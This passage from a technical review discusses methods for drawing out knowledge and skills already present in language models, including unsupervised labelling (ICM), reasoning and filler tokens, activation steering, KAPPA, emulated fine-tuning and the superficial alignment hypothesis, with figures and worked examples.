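The dataset's labels were correct answers except for the chatbot responses, where one crowd worker labeled each one. ICM beat the crowd workers' labels by 2.5 points, but the test used the majority vote of four people, so ICM may mainly have avoided individual workers' errors. On the blog posts, people were right only 60% of the time.

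These results come from base models, so they concern the gap that pretraining leaves. If a model learns almost as much from its own labels as from correct ones, the correct labels can have added little new knowledge, and SFT on about 2,000 examples must mostly have brought out what the model already knew. But the tasks only require the model to judge a supplied answer, and Gekhman and colleagues found that a model can often do this for facts it would not produce itself.

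Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of responses for a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant with RL. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they do not show that people would rate the two assistants equally.

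ICM fails when the model wouldn't make the desired distinction by itself. In one test, the model judged which of two poems was better, and poems that mentioned the sun counted as better. It did no better than chance, because nothing in the poems or the instructions indicated that preference, and a model can learn such an unusual rule only from labels.

### Simpler methods and harder tests

Part of ICM's success may come from showing the model what the task is. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues put a few randomly labelled examples in the prompt. This alone closed 53–93% of the performance gap between a bare question and a prompt with many correctly labelled examples. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so much of the gap came from the base model's failure to recognise the task.

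They then tried a method that takes less compute. It uses the model's predictions as examples for its next round of predictions and removes contradictions after each round. This closed 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning, so ICM's elaborate search may be unnecessary. A commenter on the forum post *Unsupervised elicitation of language models*, who was replicating the method, likewise found that consistency was a much larger factor.

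Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce ICM's results with its published code. On the chatbot responses, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75%, then fell to 46% before it had labelled 256 examples. They also found that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA reveals information about the correct labels. The rule requires the model to give the same label to all answers to a question that share a correct label, so recognising one obviously false answer can determine the labels of several others. The 90.9% in the table may therefore overstate the model's accuracy without this help.

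Increasing the training set from 2,000 to about 30,000 examples improved fine-tuning on correct labels by roughly another 10 points, while the simple unsupervised methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The additional correct labels probably taught the models something new, which the models' own labels could not do.

Results are more favourable for opinions and values. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) used ICM to infer how people from different groups would answer survey questions. On one international survey, examples with ICM's labels gave 71.7% accuracy, and examples with correct labels gave 71.2%. Labels that were equally accurate but less coherent did worse, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments, so coherence seems to help even when it doesn't make the labels more accurate. However, the method did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or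 Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse.

According to *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), training a model on its own coherent labels works when the pretrained model approximates the process that generated the data well. If the model has learned a common misconception, false labels that follow it may be as coherent as true ones.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a related problem by adding a distraction to the maths task, a statement in the prompt that a character agreed with one of the two solutions. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. On political statements, almost every method sorted the claims by political leaning, even when prompted to judge whether they were true. The team tested repeated prompting, which takes less compute,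 instead of ICM, and did not fine-tune the models. But ICM also looks for whatever pattern makes the labels easiest to predict, so it probably has the same weakness. Without correct labels, a developer might not notice that it had found the wrong pattern.

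## Drawing out knowledge without retraining

Developers can also draw out a model's knowledge without changing its weights. They can let the model write before it answers, change its hidden states as it runs, or combine its output probabilities with those of other models. If such a method adds no information about the answer, any new correct answer must come from knowledge already in the weights or from a lucky guess.

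### Reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes intermediate text, called a trace, before its final answer. This helps in mathematics because each step can use the result of the one before, but a question such as "Who is the author of this book?" has no steps. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning also helps with such questions. They used Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. For each of 2,000 questions, they sampled up to 100 answers in each mode. Half of the questions came from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and half asked about manufacturers, record labels, authors and spouses.

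Reasoning raised pass@k for every model on both sets, and the advantage often grew with $k$. On SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled Qwen's score in some cases. Reasoning therefore seems to help the model produce answers that it would otherwise almost never give.

Part of Qwen's gain may come from the sampling settings. Following its developers' recommendations, the team limited Qwen's choice at each step to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability with reasoning on, but only 80% with it off. The stricter limit can exclude a right answer however many samples the team draws. Gemini-2.5-Flash also improved, with the same settings in both modes, so the settings cannot explain the whole effect.

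To summarise the gain, the team averaged the relative improvement over all values of $k$, giving larger values more weight:

$$\Omega = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{100} k\,\dfrac{P_k^{\text{on}}-P_k^{\text{off}}}{P_k^{\text{off}}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{100}k},$$

where $P_k$ is pass@k. By this measure, weaker models gained more from reasoning, which the team attributes to their poorer direct recall. But $\Omega$ favours low starting scores. A rise from 10% to 15% counts as a 50% improvement, while a rise from 60% to 65% counts as 8%.

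Breaking a complex question into simpler ones does not explain the gains from reasoning, which also appear on simple questions. Of the 1,000 SimpleQA-Verified questions, 903 require only one fact, as do all the questions in the other set. Reasoning showed no clear extra benefit on the questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning, though there were too few of these to rule out a moderate difference.

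### Room for computation

Extra text may help regardless of its content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's traces with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other set. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so switching the model into reasoning mode does not explain the whole gain.

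For example, without reasoning, the model gave 2019 as the year Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year, 2018, after its own trace, which contained little more than a restated question and a plan to search. It also gave 2018 after the long meaningless trace, but not after the short one. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler increased with length up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

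With real traces, accuracy was 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on the other set, using nearly the same questions. When the model gave a single answer, the meaningless text therefore produced about three quarters of the gain from real traces on SimpleQA-Verified and almost nine tenths on the other set. Real traces had a clearer advantage when the model could make many attempts.

Each added token gets its own pass through all the layers, and later positions can attend to the results. Fixed filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, but they don't allow a longer chain of operations, because information still moves only from lower layers to higher ones. When a model writes its own text, it can put a result into a token and process it again from the first layer.

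In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what a model computes at the filler positions. They asked DeepSeek V3, a large open model, questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and placed meaningless tokens, such as dots, before the answer. Accuracy rose from 54% to as much as 72%. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the output matrix often revealed the first number at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared just before the answer position.

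One experiment tested whether the model used this information by copying the attention keys and values at the dots from one question into another that had a different fact but the same number to add. The first question's answer rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the second question's candidates, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. The information at the dots therefore affected the model's answer.

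This supports the idea that filler provides room for computation, but the tasks require more than recall. When DeepSeek got a sum of two facts wrong, both facts were still readable at the dots and only the sum was missing. Filler also raised its accuracy on systems of equations, which require no stored facts, from 31% to 61%. Filler may have improved inference more than recall in these experiments.

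### Facts that lead to the answer

Reasoning traces for simple questions often list facts about the subject. To test whether these facts help, Gekhman and colleagues extracted them from each trace, removed any that repeated the question or linked the answer to it, and gave the rest to the model as context with reasoning off. This worked much better than filler of the same length and recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning. When the list replaced the trace with reasoning on, the model matched its full-reasoning performance on the question set about manufacturers, labels, authors and spouses, using far fewer tokens.

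When asked for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, the model named Jitari Malla. With filler, it named the seventh king. When the team supplied the facts from its reasoning trace, which listed the earlier kings, it correctly named Birendra. Continuing a list of nine kings may be easier than finding a king by number. By listing the earlier kings, the model gives itself helpful context, much like the article openings that Calderon and colleagues used to test encoding.

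The lists may also contain indirect clues to the answer, because a model that has already arrived at Birendra tends to mention facts related to him. A stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer weakened the effect but did not eliminate it. The experiment shows that the facts help once the model has them, but it is less clear that the model first found the answer by writing them.

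Models can also invent these intermediate facts. The team checked every extracted fact using a version of Gemini with web search. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of traces with only correct facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, so much of this difference may not be due to the false facts. The team therefore compared traces for the same question, plotting the success rate with false facts against the rate without them. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which the team interprets as evidence of harm. But a slope below 1 can also result from noise in the success rates, some of which are based on only ten traces. Inserting false facts into otherwise correct traces would better test whether they cause wrong answers.

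Choosing only traces whose facts were all correct would raise expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other set. This requires several traces per question and a fact-checker with web access, which could often look up the answer itself. Gekhman and Herzig (2026), in *Thinking to recall*, suggest instead rewarding models for accurate intermediate facts during training, which would remove the need to check them later.

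### Which facts reasoning recovers

WikiProfile gives more direct evidence that reasoning recovers stored facts, because it tests separately whether a model encodes a fact. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts a model encoded but did not know directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts a model did not encode, although those facts may also have been harder to infer or guess.

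The profiles given earlier imply a recovery rate of 64% for GPT-5 and 58% for Gemini-3-Pro. For GPT-4.1 and Gemma3-27b, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, the rates were 34% and 21%. Training models to reason may therefore matter as much as giving them the opportunity to write out their reasoning, though these models also differ in other ways.

Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini-3-Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. The models may be answering reversed questions by generating candidate answers and checking each one, which would be inference rather than direct recall.

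More varied guessing probably does not explain the improvement from thinking, since thinking made the reasoning models' answers to the same question more consistently correct. But these models may not yet reason in the best way for recall. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised GPT-OSS-20B's recall by 1.1 points on TriviaQA and 1.3 on Natural Questions. With the same instruction, three of the four models they tested did worse in mathematics.

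### When more reasoning stops helping

Turning reasoning on can help even when longer reasoning does not. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models and found that more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most of them. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at the highest setting as at the lowest, but its accuracy stayed almost the same.

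Longer reasoning often made models more willing to answer. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined. In one trace, the model first gave a wrong date as "maybe in 2005", then made up supporting details and wrote "I am fairly sure it's 2005".

There is also a mathematical limit. Let $A$ be the right answer to a question $c$, chosen evenly from $m$ possibilities, and let $\hat p$ be the trained model. However a method queries the model, its final answer $\hat R$ satisfies

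$$I(A;\hat R\mid c)\le I(A;\hat p\mid c),\qquad \Pr[\hat R\ne A\mid c]\ge 1-\frac{I(A;\hat p\mid c)+\log 2}{\log m},$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. With 1,024 possible answers and one bit of information in the model, the error rate is at least $1-(1+1)/10$, or 80%. Reasoning cannot supply a fact that the weights neither contain nor imply. The limit does not prevent reasoning from recovering an encoded fact, because in that case the information is already in the weights. Zhao and colleagues make the same distinction between questions limited by information and those limited by computation.

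### Steering hidden states

Steering adds a direction $v$ to a model's hidden states as it generates text,

$$h' = h+\alpha v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Researchers then measure how the answers change. Jang and colleagues did this when they restored recall on list prompts, using the difference between two average states as the direction.

An early application to factual answers, *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), steers the outputs of attention heads. It trains a probe on each head to separate true answers from false ones and selects the heads with the most accurate probes. While the model generates each token, the method changes the output $z_j$ of every selected head $j$ to

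$$z'_j = z_j+\alpha\,\sigma_j\,\theta_j.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is a unit vector pointing from false answers towards true ones, and $\sigma_j$ is the typical spread of the head's outputs along it. If $\alpha$ is 10 and $\sigma_j$ is 0.2, the output moves by 2 in that direction. Scaling by the spread makes the change proportional to each head's normal variation.

On TruthfulQA, the method raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1%. It uses the same directions for every question, so the directions cannot supply the answer to any particular one. But TruthfulQA counts any answer that makes no false claim as truthful, so a model can score well by being evasive. Stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful. The higher score therefore reflects both better use of knowledge and greater caution, and does not measure how many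 stored facts the method recovered.

Steering takes almost no extra computation, since it only adds fixed vectors. But it requires labelled examples and access to the model's internal states, which most commercial providers do not give users.

### Making a choice match a probe

A fixed direction pushes every answer the same way. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, developed a method called KAPPA that calculates a different change for each question. It uses two linear probes on the same hidden state $h$. The knowledge probe learns to predict the right option, and the prediction probe learns to predict the option that the model will choose. Each gives one score per option:

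$$z_{\text{know}} = W_{\text{know}}^\top h+b_{\text{know}},\qquad z_{\text{pred}} = W_{\text{pred}}^\top h+b_{\text{pred}}.$$

KAPPA looks for the smallest change to $h$ that makes the prediction probe give the knowledge probe's scores. The smallest change uses only the prediction probe's own directions, so it has the form $W_{\text{pred}}c$ for some vector $c$. This changes the prediction scores by $W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}}c$, which must equal $z_{\text{know}}-z_{\text{pred}}$. Solving for $c$ gives

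$$h' = h+W_{\text{pred}}(W_{\text{pred}}^\top W_{\text{pred}})^{-1}(z_{\text{know}}-z_{\text{pred}}).$$

Suppose the prediction probe scores two options 3 and 1, so the model is about to choose the first option, while the knowledge probe scores them 1 and 2. If the prediction probe's two directions are perpendicular and have length one, KAPPA moves the state by −2 along the first direction and +1 along the second. The prediction scores become 1 and 2, favouring the second option. Later layers still process the changed state, so the model does not always choose the option with the higher score.

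The table shows accuracy when KAPPA changes six layers. GSM8K contains school maths problems, BBH tests reasoning, and BBQ tests social bias.

| Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe | Qwen2.5-7B | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| BBH, algorithmic | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
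| BBH, language | 59.6% | 60.2% | 63.5% | 61.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| BBQ, age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| BBQ, religion | 67.6% | 68.8% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |

The largest gains are on tests where a probe can learn a general rule from the labels. The correct answer to about half of the BBQ questions is that the text does not contain enough information. Llama chose this answer in only 13–27% of cases, while its probes chose it in 38–51%. A probe could learn to choose it more often without detecting any hidden fact. A probe can likewise learn from TruthfulQA labels which style of answer scores well, as Armstrong and colleagues' results suggested.

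KAPPA had little to correct on tests of factual knowledge. The knowledge probe was at most 0.2 percentage points more accurate than either model on science and social science questions from MMLU, on ARC-Challenge, or on the medical test PubMedQA. It had a larger advantage, of about three points, only on MMLU's humanities questions. But multiple choice can hide recall failures, so the gap may be larger when a model has to produce the answer itself.

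Probes trained on one dataset mostly failed to help on others, except when the tasks required similar skills. Park and colleagues also applied KAPPA to questions without options, using probes trained on the multiple-choice versions. Qwen's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA but fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K. Without KAPPA, Qwen had scored 47.8% on the multiple-choice version of GSM8K. It probably scored much higher on the version without options because it wrote out the calculation, which helps far more than adjusting the choice of option.

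KAPPA therefore mainly helps the model choose among options. It adds only a small matrix calculation to each token, but it needs labelled questions from the same kind of task. With a tenth of the training questions, it still beat the unmodified model in every setting tested.

### Adding a small model's tuning to a large base model

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, use output probabilities instead of hidden states. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, measures how tuning changed a small model's probabilities and applies the same change to a large base model. For each possible next token $y$,

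$$\log \tilde\pi(y) = \log\pi^{\text{large}}_{\text{base}}(y)+\left[\log\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{tuned}}(y)-\log\pi^{\text{small}}_{\text{base}}(y)\right]-\log Z,$$

where $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. All probabilities depend on the prompt and the text so far.

One of their examples asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The answer is Paris. A base model may continue the text with his year of birth, because it has not learned to answer the question. A small tuned model knows to name a place but may choose the wrong one. With made-up probabilities for three possible tokens, the calculation is:

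| Token | Small base | Small tuned | Tuned ÷ base | Large base | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 8% |
| Paris | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 80% |
| Beijing | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 13% |

The large base model would answer "1955" under greedy decoding, and the small tuned model would answer "Beijing". Combining them gives "Paris", because the small model's tuning makes years less likely and the large base model ranks Paris above Beijing. The method can therefore make a stored fact usable when the base model would otherwise give the wrong kind of answer. It cannot help if the large model ranks Beijing above Paris in this context, unless the small model's tuning happens to shift probability towards Paris.

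Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three model families, combining small models of 7 billion parameters with base models of 65 to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 questions from a forum where people ask for simple explanations. On average, adding a small model's tuning to a large base model closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small tuned model and the large tuned one. Adding a large model's tuning to a small base model mostly improved helpfulness.

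These results support the view that pretraining supplies most of the knowledge and fine-tuning mostly changes how a model responds. But the formula does not separate the two perfectly, because it treats every change from tuning as a change in behaviour, including any facts the small model learned or lost. In the table, tuning also made Beijing slightly more likely relative to Paris, and the method passes this error on to the large model.

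The factual scores are also noisy. In a check of 100 answers, GPT-4 and human raters agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error. The team examined 30 of the disagreements and found GPT-4 right in 77% of them.

Emulated fine-tuning could help show whether SFT makes a large model lose access to facts. If the large base model and the emulated model both give a fact that the directly tuned model does not, direct tuning probably caused the loss. The directly tuned models were more accurate on average than the emulated ones, so there is no sign of a large overall loss, but they could still have lost access to individual facts.

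The method avoids tuning the large model but needs three models at once, one large and two small, all with the same vocabulary. Each token takes one pass through each model. To speed this up, the small tuned model can propose several tokens, which the other models check in a single pass. On the forum questions, this raised the speed of a combination built on a 70-billion-parameter model from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens a second, compared with 9.3 for the large tuned model generating one token at a time.

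## Skills that a little training brings out

Models can fail to use skills they learned in pretraining, as well as facts. A base model may score badly on school maths problems, then do much better after training on a few hundred worked solutions. A skill has to work on problems the model has never seen, and a few hundred examples seem too few to teach that from scratch. The quick improvement suggests that pretraining had already supplied most of the skill. Researchers can test this inference most directly in small models whose skills they chose.

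### A small change on top of an old skill

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, used transformers that count letters. They made some with Tracr, a tool that turns a program directly into a transformer's weights, and trained the others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model learned during pretraining to count how often a chosen letter (*a*, *b* or *c*) occurs in a string, and was then fine-tuned to count only *b*.

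In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could find the number of *b*s by counting the *a*s and adding one. On a test string with four *a*s and two *b*s, that method gives five instead of two. Jain and colleagues call the added step a *wrapper*. If $C$ is the pretrained skill and $g$ is the wrapper, the tuned model computes $g(C(x))$, and $C$ stays intact.

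Models relied on this shortcut when only 0.1% of their counting practice in pretraining involved *b*. Models with more practice counting *b* learned to count it properly, as long as some of the training strings ruled out the shortcut.

After fine-tuning, the shortcut models were bad at counting *a*. Removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability and made the models worse at counting *b*, at least when fine-tuning had used a low learning rate. The team picked the neurons by their effect on counting *a*, but deleting so few can hardly teach a model to count, so the skill must have survived fine-tuning. A linear probe could still read the number of *a*s from the hidden states, though less accurately after fine-tuning at a higher learning rate.

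The team then trained the tuned models to count *a* again. Models that had earlier been trained heavily on *b* recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. The shortcut models took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model whose pretraining had taught it to count *b* instead of *a*. The old skill saved the shortcut models only about a third of the training, so the paper's phrase "only a few gradient steps" is too strong for them.

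To test the idea on English text, Jain and colleagues trained small models to write simple stories with features such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned these models to stop writing twists, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist during this last stage. It covers the most effective of three removal methods, at two learning rates, and a model whose pretraining data contained no twists.

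| Model | Before retraining | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| No twists in pretraining | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Twists appeared sooner in the models that had once learned them than in the comparison models. But all of these percentages are consistent with samples of only 16 stories, and if so, the lead after 30 steps is just two to four stories. The loss is better evidence, because in the tuned models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison models never reached.

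In these experiments, fine-tuning suppressed a skill that the model had used before. It similarly suppressed some facts in Ye and colleagues' models, where restoring a fraction of the weights brought answers back.

### Strengthening an existing circuit

Fine-tuning can also improve a skill that the base model already uses. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave models a list of what seven boxes contain ("The apple is in box F"), followed by an unfinished sentence such as "Box F contains the". Llama-7B completed 66% of these sentences correctly. Training it on unrelated arithmetic expressions raised this to 82%.

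To find the attention heads responsible, the team replaced the signals passing between heads with signals from a scrambled version of the problem. They kept the connections whose replacement most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, the circuit in Llama-7B had 72 heads. Some gather information about each part of the list. Others find the right object's position in the list and pass it on, and the rest attend to that position and fetch the object's name.

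The team then tested the same 72 heads in three tuned versions of Llama-7B, fixing the output of every other head at its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Whole model | 72 heads alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

The original heads reach 88–89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy, but Llama-7B already had most of that accuracy before tuning. These heads alone account for six or seven points of the 16-point improvement. When Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models separately, they found circuits of 175 heads that contained roughly the whole original circuit and did the same kinds of work. Tuning therefore both enlarged and strengthened the circuit.

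They also copied the outputs of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B while both processed the same list. Copying the heads that fetch the object's name raised Llama-7B to the tuned models' accuracy, but this is weak evidence because those outputs may contain the answer. Copying the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially. Llama-7B still had to fetch the name itself, so the base model could evidently use a better version of a signal it already produced. The study covers only one task, in which the objects are in the prompt, so it does not show that tuning improves recall from memory in the same way.

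### The superficial alignment hypothesis

If pretraining supplies most skills, a small set of examples might be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers. They took 750 from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and wrote most of the rest themselves. Their *superficial alignment hypothesis* holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people.

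On 300 test prompts, human raters judged the model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases and at least as good as Google Bard's in 58%. The model also did better than one of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. It could hold a conversation without having seen one in fine-tuning, and adding 30 example dialogues made it much better at this.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) used a prompt instead of fine-tuning in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions and three carefully styled examples before every request. With this prompt, the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B matched or beat their tuned versions on 1,000 varied requests.

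In another test, a tuned Llama 2 model wrote answers, and the base model ranked each token given the tuned model's text up to that point. The tuned model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. Most of the tokens outside the top three were related to style or caution, such as "However" and "cannot".

These figures are little evidence about individual facts. A wrong city in a 100-word answer changes only a token or two, so a tuned model could lose many facts while nearly all its tokens still matched. The base model was also given the tuned model's opening words, which may have helped it recall facts. Generating on its own, it would have picked a different token about once every four or five tokens, and any of those differences could have led to a different answer.

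### Where more examples keep helping

Both studies mainly tested open-ended requests, for which style matters a great deal. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tasks with right answers, including mathematics, programming and questions that require several steps. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples and found that accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as

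$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ depends on the model and task. If $b$ were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by 1.58, for instance from 30% to 47%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the formula can hold only over a limited range.

Formatting errors mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and more. The type of example also mattered. Llama-3-8B solved 46.5% of school maths problems after training on 1,000 worked solutions, but only 14.7% after training on the 1,000 LIMA examples. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two models' answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the maths model's 0.24% of the time. A judge that rewards a pleasant style can therefore make a model seem much more capable than it is.

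*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) reported a similar split in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. A small amount of SFT taught it the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning then improved its reasoning. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) also suggests that reasoning may be less superficial than chat style.

A model might need many examples to use an existing skill reliably, so steady improvement does not show that the extra examples taught it something new. Shrivastava and colleagues provide better evidence that large training sets teach something new, because their models gained from a larger set mainly when its labels were correct.

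Raghavendra and colleagues also wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the reported end of Llama-3-8B's pretraining data. The base model answered 8 of the direct questions correctly. A version trained to recall a relevant event before answering got 32 right, although that training included nothing about these events. The team treats both scores as poor and goes on to teach the model the facts. But the 24 additional correct answers must have come from knowledge the model already had or from better guesses, as the hypothesis predicts.

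### Measuring adaptation in bits

The disagreement partly comes from the vagueness of words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define

$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_P\{\mathrm{len}(P): \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\}.$$

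This is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target when it can use the model. The hypothesis is then that a pretrained model makes this length very small for many difficult tasks. The program can contain a prompt, examples for fine-tuning, or a set of trained weights to add to the model, so all three approaches can be measured in the same unit.

No method can calculate the true minimum length, so the team searched for short programs and reported upper bounds. They used the model to compress prompts and examples. A token with a probability of one half under the model takes 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10. Text that the model predicts with high probability therefore adds almost no length, and the total mainly reflects information the model lacks.

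Without adaptation, the three base models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Raising it another six points, to 78.4%, took about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as many. Both sides of the dispute can be right, because a tiny amount of information produces most of the improvement and the last few points require far more.

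Vergara-Browne and colleagues also compared models before and after post-training. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score of 67.6%. After post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the score. The team describes this as a collapse in the complexity of reaching strong performance, which would mean post-training makes existing skills easier to reach. However, the post-training data included the training set for this maths test, so some of the information may have moved from the program into the weights.

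### How few parameters are enough

Another way to limit how much fine-tuning can add is to train only a few of the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference in 2025, does this with randomly chosen parameters. It measures how much of the improvement from full fine-tuning each small set recovers,

$$R(n)=\frac{P_n-P_{\text{base}}}{P_{\text{full}}-P_{\text{base}}},$$

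where $P_n$ is the score after training $n$ parameters. If a base model scores 20% and full fine-tuning raises it to 70%, a score of 45% means a recovery of one half.

Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. A logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, fits the relationship between the number of parameters and the recovery. In terms of the logarithm of $n$, such a curve has the form

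$$R(n)=\frac{1}{1+(n_0/n)^k},$$

where $n_0$ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and $k$ sets the steepness. With $n_0 = 100$ and $k = 0.64$, for example, 10 parameters recover 19%, 100 recover 50%, 1,000 recover 81% and 10,000 recover 95%. Each tenfold increase brings less than the one before once the model has passed the halfway point. The good fit describes how recovery grows, but many kinds of learning produce S-shaped curves, so it doesn't reveal whether the skill was there beforehand.

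At 16 bits each, 100 trained parameters hold 200 bytes. That is too little to contain the rules of arithmetic and the English needed to read a maths problem, so nearly everything the tuned model uses must come from the frozen weights. The trained parameters might direct the model to a skill it already has.

But the frozen weights could contain only the parts of a skill. A model that can add, compare numbers and follow a list of steps might need only a small change to combine these abilities into a procedure it had never carried out. Some of the gap may also have been recovered by fixing formatting errors, since Raghavendra and colleagues found that 100 examples were enough to fix most of them. "Up to 50%" is the best result, so training the same number of parameters recovered less on other tasks or models.

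### Cheap to learn or already there

A skill that a model has but doesn't show can look exactly like a skill that it lacks, as Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They propose to tell the two apart by measuring how much useful information a model absorbs during training. If $\ell_i$ is the model's loss on training example $i$ just before it learns from that example, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's average loss on new examples, the *excess description length* is

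$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\ell_i-L_{\text{test}}).$$

Suppose two models each train on 1,000 examples, and the loss of both falls from 2.0 to 0.2. If one model's loss stays at 2.0 for ten examples and then drops to 0.2, its loss above the final value sums to 10 × 1.8 = 18 nats, or 26 bits. If the other model improves evenly over all 1,000 examples, the sum is about 900 nats, or 1,300 bits, so it absorbed 50 times as much information. Memorising random labels adds almost nothing to the sum, because it doesn't help with new examples.

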